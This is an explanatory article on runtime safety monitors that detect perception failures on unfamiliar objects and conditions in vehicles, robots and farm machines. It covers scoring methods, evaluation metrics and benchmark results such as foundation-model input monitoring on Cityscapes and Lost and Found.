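# Visual safety monitoring: how perception failures on unfamiliar objects are detected in vehicles and robots

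## What a perception monitor does

A perception monitor runs alongside a machine's perception system and raises an alarm when that system's output is not trustworthy. The perception system is the software that turns camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into a list or map of what surrounds the machine. In cars, robot arms, drones and farm machines, it usually contains neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and can fail without warning on objects or conditions missing from those examples. Developers cannot test every such condition before release, so they add a monitor to catch some failures during operation.

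### From sensor to planner

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous machine into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors record the scene. The perception system converts the recording into objects and surfaces, a planner predicts how the scene will change and picks a course of action, and low-level controllers steer and brake. The planner works from the perception system's output, so an object missing from that output has no effect on the plan.

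Most visual perception in vehicles and robots relies on two kinds of neural network. An object detector outputs boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel. Both use a list of categories fixed before training, which doesn't cover every object they may encounter. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in view of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes with no category for dogs. The network must label every pixel, so it gives each of the dog's pixels whichever listed category scores highest.

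The problem comes partly from the last layer, which typically converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to one over the known categories. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on spotting aircraft in radar images, notes that this often pushes unknown objects into an existing category with high confidence. Detectors can also miss an unknown object entirely, because they are trained to locate the listed objects and ignore everything else, as *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes, and because in use they discard any box whose confidence falls below a threshold that developers tuned on familiar test data.

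Adding a "background" category does not solve this problem. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites tests by Dhamija and colleagues in which leading detectors gave unknown objects known labels, often with high confidence, despite explicit training on background. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains that background examples teach a network to reject things already collected as negatives, but nobody can collect examples of objects they did not anticipate.

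### A mattress on the motorway

Suppose a mattress has fallen off a van and lies across the lane ahead. A detector can do four things with it.

- It reports a box around the mattress with a usable label. This requires either a "mattress" category or a catch-all such as "obstacle".
- It reports a well-placed box with the wrong label. If the label is "car", the planner will probably brake anyway. If the label is "plastic bag", it may not.
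- It reports a box of the wrong size or in the wrong place, and the planner steers for a gap that is not there.
- It reports nothing, and the car keeps its speed.

Researchers sort results into these bins by measuring how well a predicted box fits the true one. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The usual pass mark is an IoU of 0.5, which a box of exactly the right size meets if it sits up to a third of its width to one side. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studied a camera system that finds the runway during landing, set the mark at 0.7. That cuts the allowance to about 18% of the width, so a box that counts as a detection in one paper can count as an error in another. *TIDE* (2020) is a toolbox that sorts detector errors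 into wrong labels, wrong locations, background mistaken for an object, and missed objects.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), in most false detections the detector has found a real object but got its location or label wrong. A missed object, such as a mattress, is harder for a monitor to handle because many monitors grade each box that the detector outputs, and a missed object has no box. For this reason, *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) leaves missed detections out of its error probability and counts them separately.

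Some perception errors matter more than others. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian with labelling a tree as a street lamp, which may not affect how the car drives.

### Unfamiliar inputs, errors and faulty sensors

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Semantic shift is a change in what is present, such as a new kind of object, while covariate shift is a change in how known things look. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the first with a bicycle that the system has no concept of, and the second with a car that drives at night after training by day. In Hodge and colleagues' notation, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, but not the probability of each label given the input, *p(y|x)*. A mattress is a semantic shift for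 a network that never saw one in training, whereas a mattress in fog is a covariate shift for a network trained on mattresses only on clear days.

Terminology varies. Ferreira and colleagues call new categories "novelty" and reserve "semantic shift" for known objects with odd attributes, such as an overturned truck, or pedestrians in winter coats seen by a detector trained on summer images. These are more commonly called covariate shifts, because the objects still belong to known categories.

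The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as roads, speeds and weather. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how it differs from the training data. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may contain too few pictures of the sign for the network to learn it. The network may also fail to learn a sign that has plenty of pictures because of how developers set up the training. Training images can also fall outside the ODD. When Dario and colleagues wrote down an ODD for their runway detector, only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset they used fell inside it.

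An unfamiliar input, an error on a familiar input, and a degraded sensor are different problems that need different monitors and responses, though people often confuse them.

An unfamiliar input can be harmless. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, doubled the brightness of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the network still labelled 80.4% of them correctly, down from 93.7%. In the runway images, heavy artificial fog raised the share of images with an error from 20% to 29%. A monitor of image statistics rejected 95% of the foggy images, even though the detector had handled seven in ten of the rejected ones correctly.

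Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs. The network in the photograph experiment mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one, over 27 test collections and two networks. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new categories, this detector let through more than 7% of the network's errors in most runs. It did worse on blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade monitors on whether they catch wrong outputs, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. Their argument is strong for safety purposes, because errors harm the planner's decisions and unfamiliarity alone does not. However, grading monitors this way requires labelled test data on which the network's mistakes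 are known, and such data is scarce for truly unforeseen objects.

Hardware problems such as dead pixels, a blurred lens, a water drop or a loose camera mount can degrade a sensor. This produces a covariate shift, but the remedy is to clean the lens or use a backup camera rather than to train on more images of unfamiliar objects such as mattresses.

### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can use the network's inputs, its internal activations (the intermediate values the network computes before producing an answer) or its outputs. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) survey all three approaches in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* and find that none covers every kind of failure.

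Input monitors compare the incoming image with the training images. They need no access to the network and are good at detecting bad light, bad weather and broken cameras. Simple ones are poor at detecting a new object in an otherwise ordinary picture, because an object such as a mattress barely changes the frame's brightness.

Activation monitors record the range of internal values that occur during training and flag values outside it. They are closer to what the network computed, but they add processing time, and there is no settled guidance on which layer to use. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, names the input, the output and the "situation representation" as targets for monitoring, and argues that the last still lacks a proper monitor. Most surveyed activation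 monitors test whether activations are statistically unusual, while the monitor the paper calls for would test whether the specific features that the prediction relies on are present.

Output monitors use the network's own confidence or check its answers for consistency. For example, an object that flickers in and out of successive video frames suggests an error. These monitors need little computation, but the network's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar objects.

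Some designs use another sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that compares a segmentation map with lidar points, and another that runs the detector on images from a second camera and treats disagreement as a sign of a missed detection. Such cross-checks might catch an object that the detector missed entirely, like the mattress that never got a bounding box.

Dario and colleagues built three monitors for the runway detector and ran them in series. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach path. The second measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in each image, and rejected images whose values were at the extremes of the training data. The third checked whether values near the network's output were within the range it had produced for correct detections. The detector made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of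 unfamiliar runways. Each monitor alone caught errors on 4.0% to 4.6% of all images. Together they caught errors on 9.7% of all images, a little under half of the detector's errors.

The three monitors also rejected 39% of the good images, or 31.1% of all images, and only about one rejection in four was justified. Dario and colleagues judge this level of availability insufficient for safety-critical use, although they chose simple monitors to illustrate the categories and better ones surely exist.

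### The alarm and the fallback

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response in time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for each monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the event. Designers also have to plan for monitors failing through stale data, wrong thresholds or so many alerts that operators stop responding.

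A fallback is the action a vehicle or robot takes after an alarm. Common fallbacks are slowing down, stopping, handing control to a person, or switching to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect network. Ferreira and colleagues point out that such a controller is hard to build for machines that depend on vision, which leaves handover and emergency braking. Handover is dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. Milder responses suit particular causes. Software can remove haze from an image, a backup sensor can replace a broken one, and a system that cannot decide between "car" and "truck" can fall back on "vehicle". These milder responses don't help with an object from a new category, because the network has no correct label for it.

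How much an alarm disrupts operation depends on the machine. For cars, *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, 2026) combines a function monitor with an anomaly monitor so that the vehicle can keep operating after a perception failure. A landing system can discard an image and wait for the next one if it still has enough height. Tractors and construction machines move slowly and can usually stop, but people will soon stop using a machine that halts for every shadow.

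A robot arm can often try again after a failure. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tested a monitor on a real robot packing reels. The monitor checked task execution, which is broader than perception, and detected 15 of 18 failures, with no false triggers in 40 trials. The robot recovered from 13 of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends judging robot monitors on missed failures, false alarms, warning time and the cost of intervening, rather than on detection accuracy alone.

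### How researchers score a monitor

Most monitors output a number that is higher for more suspicious inputs, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. In an invented test of 1,000 images, 100 are unfamiliar. The network is wrong on 70 of these and on 50 of the 900 familiar ones, so its error rate without a monitor is 12%. The table gives the counts at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar flagged (of 100) | Familiar flagged (of 900) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Images accepted | Errors among accepted |
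|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 18 | 50% | 2% | 74% | 932 | 71 (7.6%) |
| Medium | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% | 47% | 830 | 45 (5.4%) |
| Low | 95 | 270 | 95% | 30% | 26% | 635 | 25 (3.9%) |

Recall is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of familiar images that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar images. Here it is 30%.

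Two measures summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the table's points with straight lines, from nothing flagged to everything flagged, gives an AUROC of 0.91. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and is about 0.55 for the same counts.

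The gap between 0.91 and 0.55 arises because unfamiliar images are rare. If one image in 1,000 were unfamiliar instead of one in ten, recall, false positive rate and AUROC would stay the same, but precision at the medium threshold would drop from 47% to below 1%. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) scores individual pixels and prefers average precision for the same reason, as obstacles typically cover less than 2% of the road surface.

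The risk-coverage curve deals with the network's errors directly. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate among them:

risk = (errors among accepted inputs) / (accepted inputs)

In the example, risk falls from 12% at full coverage to 3.9% at 63.5% coverage. Of the 25 remaining errors, 22 are on familiar images, because the monitor accepted only 5 unfamiliar ones. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to a few high-confidence failures, and proposes dividing the number of accepted errors by all inputs, not just accepted ones. This gives 2.5% at the low threshold. Dario and colleagues call this quantity "residual hazard" and report 10.5% for the runway detector with all three monitors on.

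*Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) points out that a machine in operation needs a single threshold. A good AUROC or average precision is therefore not enough to predict how the machine will perform.

Papers also differ in which class they call positive, as *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) documents. The definitions above treat the unfamiliar input as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used method called ODIN, treats the familiar input as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Interpolating between the rows of the table gives an FPR95 of about 39% under this definition and 30% under the other, for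 the same monitor on the same images. Average precision also changes with the choice of positive class, but AUROC does not. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging tests, mixes the conventions. It defines unfamiliar images as positive but sets the FPR95 threshold where 95% of familiar data passes, so taken literally, its false positive rate would always be 5%.

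## Experiments on whole images

A whole-image monitor gives each camera frame one unfamiliarity score. Developers build the monitor by running the training images through a neural network and storing a summary of the values it produces. The monitor then runs each new frame through the same network and measures how far the result differs from that summary. Developers usually set the alarm threshold using familiar images held back from training, for example so that 95% of them pass.

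*Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (2024) sorts these methods into four families, based on whether they use the classifier's predictions, the distance from training examples, the estimated probability density of the training data, or a second network's error in reproducing the input.

### Scores from the network's outputs

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each of its *C* categories. The softmax function turns the logits *z₁* to *z_C* into probabilities:

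p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest *p_k*, and a monitor treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The energy score uses the same logits but skips the division:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Higher energy, meaning a less negative number, suggests an unfamiliar image.

Suppose one image gives the logits (8, 2, 1) and another gives (3, −3, −4). The top softmax probability is about 0.997 for both, but the energies are about −8.0 and −3.0. The second set is the first with 5 subtracted from each logit. This doesn't change the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, but it raises the energy by exactly 5.

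This matters because networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. An image of a known car tends to produce a large logit for "car". An unfamiliar object may produce smaller logits for every category but the same gap between the top two. No threshold on softmax probability can separate the two images in the example, but an energy threshold of −5 accepts the first and flags the second.

Energy helps only if familiar images produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones, which training doesn't guarantee. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change it. An unfamiliar object with logits (8, 2, 1) would pass as familiar under both scores. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is almost exactly the negative of that logit, so it adds little to MaxLogit, a simpler score that uses only the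 top logit.

### Scores from internal features

The layer before the logits produces a list of numbers called a feature vector, written *h*. Images with similar content tend to have similar feature vectors, so a monitor can measure how far a new image's vector lies from those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the training data's normal spread. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) describes the standard version, which fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each category. The score is the squared distance to the nearest category:

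M = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

*μ_c* is the average feature vector of category *c*, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a vector 3 units from the average along the first feature scores 9, while a vector 10 units away along the second scores only 1, because the second feature normally varies that much.

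The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the data. It scales every feature vector to length 1, giving *u* = *h*/‖*h*‖, and measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training vector:

D_k = ‖u − u_(k)‖

The monitor has to store the training vectors and search them for every frame.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines features with logits. Developers first find the directions in which the training features vary most. The remaining directions form the residual subspace, where familiar images have only small components. If *r* is the part of the centred feature vector that lies in this subspace, the monitor creates an extra "virtual" logit from its length and puts it through softmax with the real ones:

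v = α‖r‖

ViM = exp(v) / (exp(v) + Σ_j exp(z_j))

The constant *α* is the average top logit in training divided by the average length of *r*, which puts *v* on the same scale as the real logits. With a virtual logit of 5, the image with logits (8, 2, 1) scores 0.05 and the one with (3, −3, −4) scores 0.88. The score therefore rises when the features point in an unusual direction or the real logits are low.

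Activation-range boxes are simpler. If *l_j* and *u_j* are the lowest and highest training values of neuron *j* in the chosen layer, the monitor raises an alarm when

h_j < l_j or h_j > u_j for any neuron j

Schotschneider and colleagues trace this design to 2019 work by Henzinger and colleagues. They also describe Box Abstraction Monitors, a 2024 version for object detectors. It joins several boxes into a more irregular region and adds very little computation.

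As the number of neurons grows, a familiar image becomes more likely to fall outside the box. After *n* training images, a new familiar image has a probability of 2/(*n* + 1) of falling outside the training range on a given neuron. With 3,000 training images and 1,000 independent neurons, about 49% of familiar images would break at least one limit. Real neurons are correlated, so the actual rate is lower, but developers may still need to widen the boxes. A box also limits each neuron separately, so an image that makes two neurons high can pass even if those neurons were never high at the same time in training.

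### Scores from reconstruction and density

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Developers train it on familiar images and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the *n* input values *x_i* and the rebuilt values *x̂_i*:

R = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

An autoencoder can also rebuild an unfamiliar object quite well if the object has ordinary edges and colours. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) names slow inference as a key disadvantage of reconstruction methods.

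Density methods estimate how probable an image or feature vector is under the training data. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as *K* bell-shaped clusters with weights *π_k*:

log p(h) = log Σ_k π_k N(h | μ_k, Σ_k)

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function *g* that maps the training vectors onto a standard normal distribution:

log p(h) = log N(g(h) | 0, I) + log |det J_g(h)|

*J_g* is the matrix of derivatives of *g*, and the term containing it corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *h*. In both cases, a low log-probability suggests an unfamiliar image.

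Density models of raw pixels can give some unfamiliar images higher probabilities than familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found this in several kinds of density model, as *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) recounts. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers. Density also fails to distinguish rare but valid scenes from truly unfamiliar ones, as *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* points out. One remedy is to compare the density with that of a second model that represents unfamiliar data.

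### Foundation-model features on driving images

The most detailed test of whole-image monitors on road scenes comes from Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They modelled the density of features instead of pixels, and took the features from visual foundation models, which are large image models that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. Their method is an input monitor, so it can run beside a supplier's closed product.

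The team fitted its monitors to the training images of Cityscapes and used the Cityscapes validation images as familiar test data. Two test sets contained new objects: Lost and Found, which shows cones, cargo and other small obstacles on real German streets, and Bravo-Synobj, which consists of Cityscapes scenes with objects added by an image generator. Other sets contained artificial fog, rain and lens flare, or real bad weather and darkness. The benchmark covered 19 versions of four foundation models (CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO), five ways of modelling their features, and seven existing monitoring methods.

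The existing methods used a segmentation network with a ResNet50 backbone, a standard mid-sized image network. GradNorm, one of these methods, scores an image by the size of the gradients it produces in the network. For comparison, the team also took features from networks trained only on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

The table uses ODIN's convention for FPR95, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor misses. Random scoring gives 95%.

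| Score and source of features | Lost and Found | Painted-in objects | Dense artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, segmentation network | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Nearest neighbour, segmentation network | 78% | 91% | 88% | 94% |
| GradNorm, segmentation network | 43% | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Gaussian mixture, ImageNet ResNet50 | 62% | 75% | 28% | 23% |
| Gaussian mixture, CLIP ResNet50 | 36% | 66% | 47% | 43% |
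| Flow, ImageNet Swin-B | 44% | 53% | 35% | 5% |
| Flow, Grounding DINO Swin-B | 16% | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The best monitor, a normalizing flow on Grounding DINO's features, had an AUROC of 0.95 on Lost and Found. It missed 16% of the images in that set and almost none in the other three. At the same threshold, it flagged 5% of ordinary street scenes, which would average one false alarm every two seconds for a camera running at ten frames a second.

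The energy score did no better than chance, even though it solves the softmax problem in the worked example. A segmentation network produces a set of logits for every pixel, and combining about two million sets into one score can hide the effect of a small object. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the energy score also failed on dense fog, which changes the entire image.

Much of the winning margin comes from using Swin-B, a larger and newer network than ResNet50. When all methods use ResNet50, CLIP's features beat the existing methods on both sets of new objects, but GradNorm is far better on fog and rain, where ImageNet features also beat CLIP's. The case for foundation models is therefore stronger for new objects than for bad weather. With Swin-B and a flow, replacing ImageNet training with Grounding DINO's cut the misses from 44% to 16% on Lost and Found and from 53% to 2%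 on painted-in objects.

This gain has two plausible explanations. Grounding DINO was trained on large object-detection datasets, which may include objects, such as road cones, that are missing from the perception network's training data. Keser and colleagues also combined features from the last three layers of Grounding DINO's image encoder, which may preserve details that the final layer loses.

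The results depend heavily on the combination of model and method. On painted-in objects, Grounding DINO's misses ranged from 2% with a flow to 85% with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training features. CLIP's largest ResNet varied less on Lost and Found, missing 23% to 27% with four of the five methods and 37% with a flow. DINOv2 missed at least 30% on Lost and Found, although its training data included Cityscapes. The benchmark has 95 combinations of model and method, and picking the best one from the test results makes it look somewhat better than it would on new data. A developer would have to choose a combination before knowing which unfamiliar objects the vehicle will meet.

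The Gaussian mixtures also have little training data for their size. With CLIP's 1,024 features, each cluster has about 526,000 parameters, but Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images. The team chose the number of clusters with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, but the parameter estimates must still be rough.

The best monitor missed 36% of images with light artificial fog and none with dense fog. On ACDC, a set of real driving images in bad conditions, it missed 2% at night, 4% in snow, 8% in fog and 35% in rain. The ACDC rain images mostly show wet roads after rain, without drops on the lens. These figures measure detection of unfamiliar images, not of errors by the perception network.

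To test whether the score also predicts errors, the team trained segmentation networks on Cityscapes and ran them on street scenes from India. The team then discarded the images that the monitor rated least familiar. They measured performance by mean IoU, which is IoU averaged over categories.

| Share of Indian images kept | Mean IoU, ResNet50 segmentation network |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 44.7% |
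| 50% | 46.9% |
| 25% | 49.4% |

The score carries some information about errors, since discarding images at random would leave the average about the same. But discarding three quarters of the images by score raised the network's average by less than six percentage points. At the threshold used in the main tests, this monitor would have rejected nearly every Indian image, including those the network handled best. Keser and colleagues note that the experiment assumes a perfect response to each rejected image, equivalent to a flawless handover to a backup driver who makes no mistakes.

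The team timed the feature extractors on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card, with images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. CLIP's ResNet50 processed 63.7 images a second, or about 16 milliseconds each. The more accurate Swin-B version of Grounding DINO processed 16.3 a second, or about 61 milliseconds each. Scoring the features takes more time, and a car's computer also has to run the perception network. The team suggests checking only every few frames, which delays the alarm, or shrinking the images, which removes detail from small objects.

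### Which family of scores works best

A benchmark presented in April 2026 at AST, a conference on software testing, compared nine detectors from four families on simulated and real driving images. The families were based on distance, density, reconstruction, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce realistic images. The benchmark automatically created its unfamiliar images using three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. It measured AUROC, average precision, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) at five thresholds, and inference time.

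Distance-based detectors performed best overall and most consistently across datasets and conditions, with density-based detectors close behind. Reconstruction and GAN detectors varied more. This is evidence against relying on reconstruction error, which earlier driving studies often tested on its own. But every unfamiliar image in the benchmark was an altered version of a normal scene, so the ranking applies to weather and attacks and could differ for new objects, such as a mattress.

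The features probably matter at least as much as the formula, which would explain why this result differs from that of the nearest-neighbour score in Keser and colleagues' benchmark, a distance method that did barely better than chance on most sets. That score used features from a network trained to label Cityscapes pixels, a task that doesn't require the network to preserve other information. Average cosine similarity to the training images, a simple measure that compares the directions of two feature vectors, worked well on CLIP's features, missing only 24% of Lost and Found images with CLIP's largest ResNet. Autoencoder features did poorly with every density and distance method, and the best combination missed 56%.

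### Image quality on farm machines

Farm machines often face a simpler problem than new objects, because dust, mud and low sun can spoil the image itself. *Monitoring runtime input data distribution for the safety of the intended functionality* (Lee, Schätzle and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for this case, called an image quality safety model. It uses each image to estimate the level of confidence that the perception system will work as intended. If the estimate falls below a minimum performance threshold, the monitor classifies the system as unsafe for highly automated work.

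The team tested the monitor on 1,592 images that were clear, dirty, foggy, covered in raindrops or overexposed. It sorted them into safe and unsafe with accuracies from 97.6% to 98.9%, or about 18 to 38 mistakes if each accuracy covers the full set. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting an image from a blinded camera, which could injure someone, and rejecting a clear image, which stops the tractor unnecessarily. The test set also has a different proportion of good and bad images than a camera would record on a farm, so the monitor's accuracy could differ there, for example during a dry week.

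The high accuracy is probably due partly to the narrow task. Dirt, fog and overexposure change large parts of an image, and developers can list them in advance and collect examples. Tesla's degradation detection, which has to detect poor camera visibility, addresses a similar problem on public roads. But like other simple input monitors, a quality monitor would not flag a sharp, well-lit picture of an animal that the perception system has never encountered.

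### Do the test sets resemble the road?

Many of the methods above became known through tests on small images. Schotschneider and colleagues list 16 monitoring studies from 2019 to 2024, and eight of them use CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels and a single object that fills most of the frame, while a Cityscapes street image has 2,048 times as many pixels and dozens of objects. A new object changes almost all of a CIFAR-10 image, so good results there give little reason to expect that a method will detect an object in a small corner of a street scene.

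In the survey's table, five of the six studies up to 2021 use one of the two small sets, but only three of the ten from 2022 onwards do. Some of the later studies use driving datasets such as KITTI, nuScenes and BDD100K, and several monitor object detectors instead of image classifiers. General image benchmarks have also become harder. For example, OpenOOD v1.5, which Zhang (2024) describes, considers semantic and covariate shift at the same time.

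Even with larger images, familiar and unfamiliar test images can differ in more than the objects they show. In the Lost and Found experiment, they came from different recording projects, so a monitor could separate them by the streets, the road surface or the time of day without detecting the obstacles. A good control would be to test the monitor on Lost and Found scenes with empty roads. If it flagged those as often as the scenes with obstacles, it would be responding to the setting.

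The same doubt is stronger for the sets that combine new objects with new surroundings. Most foundation-model monitors accepted almost none of the images from India or from SegmentMeIfYouCan, a collection of unusual road scenes. Keser and colleagues expected this, because the two shifts together depart further from the training data. Because the surroundings also changed, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence that the monitors detect new objects. Bravo-Synobj controls the surroundings better because it uses Cityscapes scenes, but the image generator may leave faint traces that a sensitive monitor can detect. ACDC is the best controlled of these tests for weather, because it pairs each bad-weather image with a clear-weather image from the same place.

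The familiar images are also too similar to the training data. Cityscapes validation images come from the same project and camera setup as the training images, whereas a car in service encounters roadworks, street festivals and new models of bus. Many of these scenes are unusual but harmless, and flagging them would push the false alarm rate above 5%. The validation set has 500 images, so the 95% threshold depends on the 25 least familiar of them. To set a threshold for one false alarm in 10,000 frames, 500 images are far too few.

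### One small object in a normal street

The mattress on the motorway shows why a single score per image works poorly for small objects. Suppose the mattress is 2 metres wide and 0.3 metres high, and the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a resolution of 2,048 by 1,024. The mattress then covers the following share of the image.

| Distance | Size in the image | Share of all pixels |
|---|---|---|
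| 50 m | 80 × 12 pixels | 0.05% |
| 20 m | 200 × 30 pixels | 0.29% |
| 10 m | 400 × 60 pixels | 1.14% |

If the mattress is 50 metres away and the reconstruction error is 100 times higher on it than elsewhere, the average error for the whole image would rise by only about 4.5%. Ordinary differences between streets could easily change the average by more. If the monitor first shrinks the frame to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for foundation models, the mattress becomes about 9 pixels wide and 3 high. The signal grows as the car approaches, but the car then has less time to brake.

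The Lost and Found results suggest that foundation-model features, which do not simply average pixels, can preserve some information about small obstacles. But the benchmark does not report results by object size or distance, so the missed 16% of images could include most of those with distant obstacles. A useful test would place the same object in the same street at several distances and report the detection rate at each.

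A monitor could score each part of the image separately and use the highest score, so that the rest of the street doesn't dilute the object's effect. But this creates many more chances for a false alarm. If the monitor divides the image into 2,000 independent patches and should flag no more than 5% of normal images, each patch can raise a false alarm on only about one in 39,000 normal images. Keser and colleagues make a similar argument for whole-image scores over pixel-level scores, which mark the unfamiliar region but often produce false alarms somewhere in the frame. They add that one unfamiliar region makes others in the same image likely, so the system should reprocess the entire frame. This reasoning fits a change of weather or country better than a single mattress. A whole-image alarm also doesn't give the planner the mattress's position, so the planner can slow the car but cannot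 steer around the obstacle.

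## Experiments on unfamiliar objects in a scene

A monitor can locate an object outside the trained categories by scoring every pixel, by training the network to label objects "unknown", by checking the internal features of each detected box, or by ignoring categories and detecting anything that takes up space.

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025).

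### Scoring pixels and masks

A monitor can apply the softmax, energy or top-logit score to each pixel separately. This gives a map of how unfamiliar each part of the image looks. The monitor flags pixels whose score passes a threshold, and software groups touching flagged pixels into objects.

Scoring adds almost no time to segmentation. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) timed five such scores on lidar scans, which consist of points instead of pixels. The scores added at most 0.25 milliseconds per scan on a desktop graphics card, while the segmentation networks took 51 to 180 milliseconds.

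However, pixel scores are noisy. Uncertainty is often high along the border between two familiar surfaces, such as a road and a kerb, so a thin strip of uncertain pixels can look like a small obstacle.

Newer segmentation networks such as Mask2Former predict whole regions. They output a set of masks, each with a probability for every category. A score called "rejected by all" (RbA) uses these masks to measure how much support a pixel has from the known categories. If mask *q* covers pixel *x* with strength *m_q(x)* and assigns probability *p_q(c)* to category *c*, the score in simplified form is:

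s_c(x) = Σ_q p_q(c) · m_q(x)

RbA(x) = −Σ_c s_c(x)

For example, a road pixel with a support of 0.95 for "road" and almost none for anything else scores about −0.95. A mattress pixel with 0.10 for "car" and 0.05 for "road" scores −0.15, which is higher and so more suspicious. Converting the mattress pixel's support into probabilities that sum to one would give "car" 67% and hide how weak the support was.

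Mask-based methods tend to mark a whole object as familiar or unfamiliar. This gives cleaner outlines, but if a mask for a known category covers an unfamiliar object, every pixel of the object looks normal. In an example from Nekrasov and colleagues, their lidar network labelled a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high certainty.

### Training a network to answer "unknown"

Developers can also show the network examples of unfamiliar objects during training, usually by mixing in pictures from another dataset. Chan, Uhlemeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation*, found that training for high entropy on such objects, meaning probabilities spread evenly over the categories, beat other recent methods. A typical loss for this has two terms:

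L = −mean over familiar pixels [log p_true] − λ · mean over outlier pixels [(1/C) Σ_c log p_c]

The first term rewards the correct label on familiar pixels. The second is smallest when all *C* categories are equally likely, or about 5% each for the 19 categories of Cityscapes. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two.

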